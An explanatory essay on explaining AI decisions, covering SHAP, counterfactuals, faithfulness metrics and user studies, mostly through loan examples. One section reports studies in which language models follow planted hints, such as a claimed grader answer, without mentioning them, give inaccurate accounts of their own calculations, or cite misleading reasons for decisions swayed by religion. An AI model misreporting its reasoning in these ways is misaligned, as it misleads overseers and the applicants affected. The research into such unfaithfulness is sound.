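For an applicant who has both income and savings, income adds 0.2 to the score if it is counted first and 0.8 if it is counted after savings, which averages 0.5. Savings add 0.1 if they are counted first and 0.7 if they are counted after income, which averages 0.4. The two averages add up to the applicant's score of 0.9.

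A second model adds 0.5 for income and 0.4 for savings. It gives the same applicant the same score and attributions. But it gives someone with an income and no savings 0.5, while the first model gives 0.2. If the applicant spends the savings and applies again, a lender with a pass mark of 0.45 would lend under the second model and refuse under the first. The attributions are exact for both models, but they omit the most important fact about the first, which is that income and savings raise the score far more together than separately.

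Lundberg and Lee's case for SHAP rests on a theorem. They ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the shares, plus a fixed baseline, add up to the score.
- Missingness: an absent input gets a share of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, its share does not fall.

Among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values have all three properties. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one replaces its rule-of-thumb weights with weights from a particular formula.

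*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, notes that the theorem makes the values unique only once somebody has fixed v, and that the choice of v has consequences. An ordinary model cannot run with inputs missing, so the user has to decide what to put in their place. One option is to average over people who share the known values, and another is to fill the gaps with values drawn at random from the data. Suppose a model ignores postcode, but people in some postcodes earn more. Averaging over similar people gives postcode a share of the score, because postcode carries information about income. Random filling gives postcode no share, but it makes the model score combinations that may not exist, such as a retired person of 19. A lender could therefore report that postcode mattered or that it did not, and defend either statement with the same theorem.

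Another reason users rarely see exact values is the amount of computation they require. The formula uses every possible set of inputs, and the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion sets. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the outcome

Wachter and colleagues propose explaining decisions without describing the model. A lender, for example, would tell a rejected applicant that their income was £30,000 and that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. A counterfactual explanation like this states how the input would have had to differ to change the decision. It is meant to help people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it and show them what to change.

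To find one, a computer searches for an input x′ that is close to the applicant's x but gets the desired score y′. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises a score that misses the target and the second penalises distance. The computer raises λ step by step until the score is near enough. Wachter and colleagues recommend the distance

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much item k typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change of £1,000 in income small and a change of ten years in age large. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squares, favours answers that alter a few items and leave the others alone, which people find easier to follow.

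The choice of distance measure can completely change the advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for changes that would raise one Black student's below-average prediction to the average. The student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Using plain squared distances, the search changed the student's race to white, the grade average to 5.3 and the exam score to 28.9, although US grade averages normally stop at about 4. When they scaled each item by its spread, the search on the same network again changed the race to white, but gave a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4. Before they restricted race to its two recorded values, the search had also returned a race of −0.3.

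These results are evidence that the network used race. But race may still have affected a decision when a counterfactual does not change it, since a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to look for bias than explanations of single decisions.

A search for a counterfactual can also end at a case that could never occur. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers use almost the same calculation to find the smallest change to a picture that alters its label, and people can often barely see the change. A correct counterfactual that told someone to alter a few hundred pixels by an invisible amount would be useless as an explanation.

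A counterfactual is a smaller and more definite claim than an attribution. Anyone who can query the model can check it by running the model once on x′. It may still be unhelpful, for example if it depends on something the applicant cannot change, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several.

### Three measures of faithfulness

Attributions are harder to check because their meaning is less clear. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Everyone in the debate wants explanations to be faithful, and the notices that US lenders must send to refused applicants depend on it, but researchers have turned this definition into many different formulas. Here s(x) denotes the model's score in favour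 of the outcome being explained.

Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict what happens when the input changes. If I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, and φ·I is the effect that the attributions predict,

infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

Lower is better. The two other measures apply to a short list R of the inputs that supposedly mattered:

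sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

A low sufficiency value is good, despite the name, because it means the listed inputs nearly support the score on their own. Comprehensiveness should be high, which means the score falls sharply when those inputs are removed.

In the income and savings example, an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the lender gives income as the only reason for the score of 0.9. Without income the score falls to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8, which is excellent. With income alone the score is 0.2, so sufficiency is 0.7, which is poor. The Shapley values do badly on infidelity if the tester removes one input at a time. They predict drops of 0.5 and 0.4, but the real drops are 0.8 and 0.7, so the infidelity is 0.09. Only attributions of 0.8 and 0.7 would bring it to zero, but they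 add up to 1.5 instead of the score of 0.9, so no attribution for this applicant can have zero infidelity and also satisfy local accuracy.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that the three measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses one model with four inputs, a case that scores 20, and three explanations. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the list R consists of the two inputs with the largest weights.

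| Explanation | Weights on inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A does best on infidelity because its weights equal the drops in the model's score when a tester removes each input by itself. It does worst on the other two measures. B does best on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. Adding an input never lowers the model's score, so the model is not especially strange. Dividing every score and weight by 20 would turn the scores into ordinary probabilities without changing the rankings.

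A constructed example cannot show how often such reversals happen. Shanklin and colleagues cite other work in which measures gave conflicting results for real explanations, and they expect such conflicts. A list such as "income, savings" could mean that the decision depended on these items or that they were enough to produce it. Requiring the list to be accurate does not settle which meaning is intended. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that testers should choose a measure that suits the explanation's use and justify the choice.

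This seems right, and it matters in practice. An applicant who wants to overturn a refusal needs to know what it depended on, which is closer to comprehensiveness. A judge who asks whether the stated grounds would have led to the refusal on their own is asking about sufficiency. But all three measures test the model on inputs with parts removed or altered, and a model may behave oddly on inputs unlike those in its training data, so a bad score may reflect a problem with the test rather than the explanation.

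Because several methods, settings and measures are defensible, a provider with something to hide can select the explanation that is hardest to contest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, cite research in which developers shaped a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always looked harmless. A provider's own explanation is therefore weak evidence that its model is fair, since a biased model can come with reasons that appear innocent.

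### How much one explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues' own results apply even when the provider is honest and calculates everything exactly. They observe that faithfulness alone is a low standard, because an explanation that just repeats the score is perfectly faithful. They ask instead whether an explanation gives the recipient any information about the model beyond the score.

Let F be the set of all functions that the recipient thinks the model might be, for instance all decision trees. Once an applicant x₀ learns the score f(x₀), only some of them remain possible:

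F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}.

The explanation then removes those that would have produced a different explanation:

F_explain = {g in F_predict : g has the same explanation at x₀}.

The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, for a random sample of other people, the functions in F_explain can produce fewer combinations of scores than the functions in F_predict. If both sets of functions can always produce the same combinations, the applicant learns nothing from the explanation about how the model treats anyone in any such sample.

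Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for several common methods.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope of the score at x₀) | any differentiable function | a function whose slope can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
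| Counterfactual that is certainly the closest | none of the classes studied | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

They count LIME as a variant of gradient explanation. The negative results also apply to any explanation that can be derived from the slope at x₀, but LIME with a wide neighbourhood may not be one of these.

The proof for SHAP relies on the flexibility of deep decision trees. Apart from the average score, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on how the model scores inputs that share at least one value with the applicant's, such as the same exact income. A deep enough tree can put each person in any finite sample into their own tiny region and give them any score, without changing the scores that determine the applicant's SHAP values. Those values are therefore compatible with any scores for the other people. More explanations do not help, since the same argument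 works for any finite number of them.

The result also holds for additive models whose curves are trees of any depth, even though SHAP returns exactly what each curve in such a model contributes, measured from the curve's average. SHAP gives this contribution at only one point on the curve. An applicant who learns what 14 months in a job contributed does not know what 15 months would contribute, because the curve could jump in between. The readers of the pneumonia model in the previous section were better off because they saw whole curves.

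A counterfactual x′ is more informative if it is guaranteed to be the closest one to the applicant. Everyone closer to the applicant than x′ must then get the same decision as the applicant, so the counterfactual describes the system's decisions across a whole region. The search methods used in practice do not guarantee that x′ is the closest.

These theorems cover only what the recipient can exclude with certainty. That standard is strict, because a bank's model is seldom as erratic as the mathematics allows, and a doctor using a model may reasonably judge that it probably isn't. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to later work and accept that explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data. The standard for calling an explanation "informative" is also lenient in one respect. Their proof for trees of limited depth requires a sample about as large as the number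 of endpoints, which for 40 levels of questions is over a trillion people. An explanation could therefore meet the standard and still help no one. They regard informativeness as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

### The advice to save $10,000

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a loan example that shows what an uninformative explanation can do to someone who acts on it. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank's counterfactual explanation is that she should increase her balance to $14,000. She works out that if she raises her income to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

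Her plan depends on things the bank has not told her. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good as $14,000, that a higher income would do no harm, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people roughly the same advice, and that the advice therefore reflects a sensible policy about savings.

All of this may be true if the boundary between approvals and refusals is smooth. But a random forest can have a very irregular boundary, with small islands of approval surrounded by refusals. The point the bank found, at age 32 with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000, might lie on such an island. If so, the applicant might still be refused at 34, with an income of $55,000 and a balance of $14,000. The bank's statement would have been correct, but she would have spent two years following it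 for nothing. She had no way to tell which kind of boundary the model had.

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an explanation card, a short text that states which conclusions the recipient may draw. To write one, the provider has to examine how the model behaves for cases close to the applicant's and close to the suggested change. Their example uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data. The bank tells an applicant without savings to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutsche Marks. It adds on the card that any amount above 100 marks will also work, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Applicants under 26.5 with little saved and no checking account receive the same decision and advice.

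They prove that a counterfactual becomes informative when it comes with such a region of stability, around either the suggested change or the applicant. Knowing only that more savings never reduce the applicant's chances is not enough to make it informative.

A second card deals with SHAP. A doctor sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for age in a model's prediction of heart disease for a 43-year-old patient. In a plot of many patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age, so the doctor infers that this patient's predicted risk would rise too. Günther and colleagues found a patient for whom it fell. Changing the age also changed the SHAP values of other inputs, possibly including chest pain during exercise, and the plot showed only the value for age. Their card therefore takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each and draws a band around the resulting changes in prediction. The doctor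 can use the plot as a guide to the model if the band is narrow, but should not if it is wide.

The cards are a sensible response, mainly because they make the provider responsible for saying what its explanation supports, but they have clear limits. The stable region may be so small that no real person could stay inside it, and then the card can only show that the advice is fragile. Each method and each use needs its own card, and the one for SHAP is already quite technical. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether recipients understand the cards better than explanations alone. The applicant also has to trust the provider to examine the model honestly. In the German example, the lender already had a readable model, so it could have shown the applicant the relevant branches of the tree.

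### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that improving explanations of opaque models cannot make them trustworthy. A perfect explanation would make the original model unnecessary, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong, and so cannot trust it for any particular case.

The inventors of these methods accept the first half. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They hope to avoid the problem by explaining one decision at a time. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties that researchers want explanations to have, describes this as an attempt to be both faithful and simple by covering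 less of the model's behavior. The loan example shows a weakness of this approach, because the applicant does not know how much of that behavior her explanation covers.

Rudin adds that an imitation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. ProPublica, a US news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. That model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in all her datasets, and that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond that correlation. If so, a statement such as "the model predicts arrest because this person is Black" could predict the scores fairly well and still be false about how COMPAS produced them. SHAP can mislead its users in the same way when it averages over similar people, as with the postcode that a model ignored.

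The dilemma is a strong objection to explanations that imitate a model, but it does not apply to every explanation. "With $14,000 in your account and everything else unchanged, we would have approved the loan" is a true statement about the model rather than an imitation of it, although it leaves out almost everything. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is therefore too strong. They must be incomplete, however, and that can be nearly as bad. In an example Rudin gives from image recognition, a map of the pixels that influenced a network's output looked essentially the same whether it was meant to explain why the picture might contain a Siberian husky or why it might contain a flute.

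*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers Rudin by comparing explanations to scientific models. Physicists learn a great deal from idealised models that are, strictly speaking, false. A simplified explanation can likewise give real understanding as long as its users know where it departs from the truth. The paper adds that interpretable models also simplify the world.

The first part of this reply is convincing for people who can meet its condition. A rough explanation is good enough for an engineer who finds that a classifier relies on the word "Posting", because the engineer can remove the word and test the classifier again. A physicist who ignores friction knows when friction matters. Refused applicants have the most at stake, but they don't know when the factors a LIME explanation leaves out matter, so they can't meet the condition unless the lender supplies something like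 an explanation card.

An interpretable model, such as an additive one, may be wrong about borrowers, but the lender uses it to make the decision, so an applicant who reads it sees the actual grounds for a refusal, including any mistakes. A simplified account of an opaque model might not show those grounds. A lender may be able to justify a decision without tracing how the model produced it, but it cannot claim to have traced that process when it has only approximated it.

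Even in science, explanations of accurate models can suggest hypotheses, but only outside evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory, can confirm them. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish a reliable model, which predicts outcomes correctly, from a faithful explanation, which describes the model correctly. They argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not establish that the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

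A perfectly faithful explanation of a network trained on the pneumonia data would probably show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. That would be true of the network, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat people with asthma could recognise it as a danger.

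## The reasons a language model gives for its own answers

A lender that uses a large language model to assess applications can fill in its letter without LIME or SHAP by asking the model for its reasons. The model generates a fluent paragraph that fits the case, using the same network and procedure that produced the decision.

Most language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, selecting a likely next token based on all the text so far. They generate explanations of their answers in the same way, and nothing in this process guarantees that an explanation will match the calculation behind the answer.

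A language model's stated reasons can help produce its answer only if the model writes them first. Many models write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and the network then calculates the answer from a text that includes this reasoning. Reasons that a model gives when someone asks afterwards are always post-hoc explanations. Reasoning that comes first may still contribute little to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability (2026)* cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models can go on writing reasoning long after their answer is settled.

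### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, and traced part of the calculation inside it. They found two parallel paths. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5, and combining the two results gave 95.

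The researchers asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same two paths. In their view, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned separately to add through training that adjusted its internal numbers until the answers came out right.

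The schoolbook method justifies the answer by showing that 95 is correct, but it is a false description of how the model got there. A reader who checked the explanation would find no mistake in it, so checking whether stated reasons make sense is a poor test of whether they are faithful.

The evidence for the two paths is indirect. Lindsey and colleagues studied a more readable replacement that imitates the network, so Rudin's objection to imitations applies to their work too. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they also intervened in the original model and showed that the last-digit component affects what it writes. The same component was active when the model was completing the year of a journal citation, and replacing it with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

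One simple sum is not enough to show that a model's explanations of its own answers are usually false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem involving the square root of 0.64, where the researchers found that an intermediate step in the model's written reasoning also occurred inside the model. When the problem involved the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because their method captures only a fraction of what the network computes.

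### Planted hints

Tracing a model's internal calculation takes hours of work even for a short prompt, so most tests of stated reasoning use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers add a cue that changes the model's answer to a question, then check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that their cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, swayed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

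Young repeated the experiment with twelve models, including DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five written hints. Another model then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint.

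| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. A second method of classifying the same responses gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The differences between hints are probably more informative. Models were least likely to mention an earlier answer or an expert's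 opinion. A loan file could easily contain something similar, such as a note that a colleague had already recommended refusal.

Models often write their reasoning in a separate section before a visible answer with its own, shorter explanation, and the two may give different reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say (2026)* examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning section in 55.4% of cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Nobody had asked them for a complete account, so the visible answers were not necessarily false. But a lender that sends an applicant only the visible answer may be leaving out the factor that changed the decision.

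### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The hint test still works on newer models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe applied it to eleven of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). They used questions that each model could usually answer correctly. A simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. A complex hint gave a sum to work out, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, which makes 26, and dividing by 4 leaves 2, so the hint points to option C.

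All eleven models followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. With simple hints, GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. For two other models, the difference was only 3 points. With complex hints, the difference fell to around zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always wrote out the calculation.

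Dhoot and colleagues take their explanation from earlier work by Emmons and colleagues. When a model can use a simple hint in a single pass through its network, its written reasoning is a rationalisation and can leave the hint out. If a calculation is too long for one pass, the model has to write down intermediate steps and use them, so the text becomes part of the computation. The experiment does not fully establish this, because models may also be less likely to follow a hint once they have worked through it in writing.

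If the explanation is right, stated reasoning is most reliable on tasks that are hard for the model. It would then be less reliable for credit decisions, since a current model can probably weigh a few facts about an applicant in one pass. Which tasks are hard also varies between models. Most of the eleven models needed to write out long multiplications, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed to.

Training can make a model's stated reasons less faithful while improving its answers. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. An early version often described giving in to the hint, in one case writing "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage of training, it followed hints in 15% of cases instead of 19%. When it did follow one, it was more likely to omit the hint from its reasons, and it sometimes constructed a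 derivation that ended at the planted answer. The comparison covers only one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

### Unstated grounds in loan decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unstated factors in simulated decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in a single respect, and counted how often each of seven models accepted one and rejected the other. They classed a factor as unstated if it had a statistically significant effect but the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

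On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected the first, and its stated reason was that the applicant's debts were too high for their income. It approved the second, and its stated reason was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

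As its subtitle indicates, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) rejects the assumption that reasoning is unfaithful if it leaves out an influence. This objection is reasonable, because no short account can mention everything. The explanation in the loan example is harder to defend, because the debts were the same in both versions and so cannot explain why the decisions differed.

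Each response would look reasonable on its own. The effects were also small, at roughly 3 to 5 points for the factors found in hiring. Detecting them required comparing many applications, which a lender can do but an applicant with only one letter cannot.

### Whether self-explanations help people predict a model

An explanation that omits something may still help a reader anticipate what the model will do in other cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. Five other models saw the first case and the answer to it, and predicted the answer to the second. They did this with and without the original model's explanation. If a is their accuracy without the explanation and b their accuracy with it,

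gain = (b − a) / (1 − a).

An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% would count as a gain of one third, because it would remove a third of the errors. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore provide useful probabilistic information, which Günther and colleagues' theorems do not cover.

It is less clear how much of the benefit of a model's explanations comes from its access to its own workings. Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer. Averaged by model family, these produced gains of 28% to 33%, and the models' own explanations did only 1.7 to 4.3 points better. The difference was consistent, so self-explanations do seem to contain some information that other models lack. But most of the benefit apparently comes from having any plausible account of the answer.

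Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The study's results cover explanations given both before and after answers.

### Language models with readable parts

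Developers can also constrain a language model so that part of its calculation serves as the explanation. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program gives the answer. Anyone who can read the program can follow exactly how it produces the answer, but the method works only for questions that a program can express.

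Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply a constraint to open-ended text. Their model, Steerling-8B from the developer Guide Labs, has about eight billion adjustable numbers. Like other language models, it condenses the text it is working on into a list of numbers, h, from which it scores possible tokens. But it first has to express h as a sum,

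h = k + u + ε.

Here k combines concepts that have human-readable labels, u combines concepts that the model formed in training and nobody labelled, and ε is whatever is left over. The step from h to the scores is linear, so the score of any token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = contributions of labelled concepts + contributions of unlabelled concepts + remainder.

This is the same form as the additive pneumonia model, with concepts in place of age and temperature. An automated system labelled the training text using a library of over 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to style. Training penalizes the model when a labelled concept doesn't match its annotations, and a further technique discourages the model from relying on the remainder.

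For any passage the model writes, a reader can trace which words in the prompt and which concepts contributed most to it, and find similar passages in the training data. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that these similar passages only resemble the output and may not have caused it. A user can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

They define a faithful attribution by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires it to predict the effect of an intervention:

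|actual change in score − predicted change| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance set in advance. For changes to a concept's contribution in the final sum, the agreement is exact and ξ is zero. The second condition, validity, requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model met in training. This deals with a weakness of the faithfulness measures in the previous section, which may test a model on inputs unlike any it has seen. Steerling-8B learned by filling in hidden words, so hiding a word from it creates a familiar situation.

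The constraint seems to reduce performance only slightly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, although those models had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison does not separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of less training. In separate experiments, Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept sum and found a small loss in performance that did not grow as computing power increased a thousandfold. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how much the constraint would affect performance in the largest commercial models.

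Steerling-8B fails Lipton's simulatability test, since nobody could work through its calculations by hand. It only partly passes his decomposability test, because the final sum has named terms but also a remainder and far more unlabelled concepts than labelled ones. The result is also mixed by de Regt's criterion. People can roughly predict which words will become less likely when a concept is suppressed, but not which concepts a new prompt will activate, because an ordinary opaque network determines that. The model is like a much improved version of the lender's formula 3z₁ − 2z₂, with names for some of the z's. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

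A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation would give the concept's exact contribution to the score without revealing that gender had played a part. If a lender's model had a similar fault in a concept labelled "employment history", a refused applicant could see the correct figure for that concept and have no reason to suspect discrimination.

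## What explanations do to the people who receive them

Researchers who test explanations on people measure three outcomes. They use ratings to measure whether people feel they understand a system, and tests with right and wrong answers to measure whether people can predict its outputs or correct its mistakes. To measure whether people are willing to accept its decisions, they look at whether people trust it, follow its advice or intend to appeal. An explanation can improve any one of these without improving the others. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results were often inconsistent across trust, understanding and task performance.

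### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists had shown that the feeling of understanding is unreliable well before explainable AI became a common concern. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items.

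Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is more specific than general overconfidence, because people overestimated how well they understood mechanisms more than they overestimated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

The participants discovered the gap only because they had to produce an explanation themselves. A refused applicant only reads one and is not asked to use it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI may enlarge the illusion, since people tend to think they know what they can easily look up and may mistake a shallow answer from a trusted source for a deep one. A 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues, which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises, provides some direct evidence. People who had read explanations of a model felt they understood it but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions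 in new cases.

Researchers still often measure only whether people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations to accompany charts about another AI system. Participants' ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and their ratings of trust rose too. These ratings don't show whether participants could predict the system better than before.

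### What refused applicants felt and what they could do

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, measured both how people felt and what they were able to do. Four groups of 100 French adults imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group received no explanation, and another saw a points table. For the other two, the algorithm was a small neural network about as accurate as the table. One group saw Shapley values for the six inputs, and the other saw two counterfactuals covering the loan's amount and length.

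Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered two test questions on each topic, so the test scores run from 0 to 2.

| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the algorithm | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Knew whether an item had helped or hurt | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Felt able to change the application and get the loan | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
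| Chose the better change | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Felt able to predict another application | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Predicted the effect of other changes | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People who saw Shapley values were best at telling whether an item had counted for or against them, which is what Shapley values show. They also felt better able to improve their application, but were hardly better at it than people who had received no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that they knew which items mattered but not how changing them would affect the decision. One correct answer was to ask for a loan of €3,500 instead of €1,000. An applicant who knew only that the amount had counted against them might well have asked for less.

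Counterfactuals helped people choose a better change, though people still scored only about half marks on the two items the counterfactuals covered. People who saw counterfactuals also felt more able to predict decisions on other applications, but were worse at it than people given no explanation. John-Mathews thinks the counterfactuals drew attention away from the other inputs, and warns that a company could use them to do this. The result is preliminary, comes from small groups and is one of many comparisons, so it supports the warning as a possibility more than as a general effect. In another loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who saw that information without an explanation. In these two studies, counterfactuals did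 not create a general feeling of understanding.

Only the points table improved all three ratings and all three test scores. Its readers could look up most of the test answers, which is fair because a real applicant with the table could do the same. But this table had only six items, and the participants had nothing to do except read it.

### Predicting a model and missing its mistakes

People who use a model to make their own decisions have more to pay attention to. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports that 3,800 Americans across four experiments estimated the sale prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and most also saw the same predictions from a linear model. Some of these also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square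 foot. The model appeared to use either two facts or all eight.

In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what price a model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. Another 252 estimated the prices without a model. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model predicted its output much better than the other groups predicted their models' outputs, with errors about 0.9 standard deviations smaller, judging by the reported test statistics. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had seen only the predictions of the eight-fact model. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

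Near the end, participants saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the weight on bathrooms stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment with 750 people and prices one-tenth as high.

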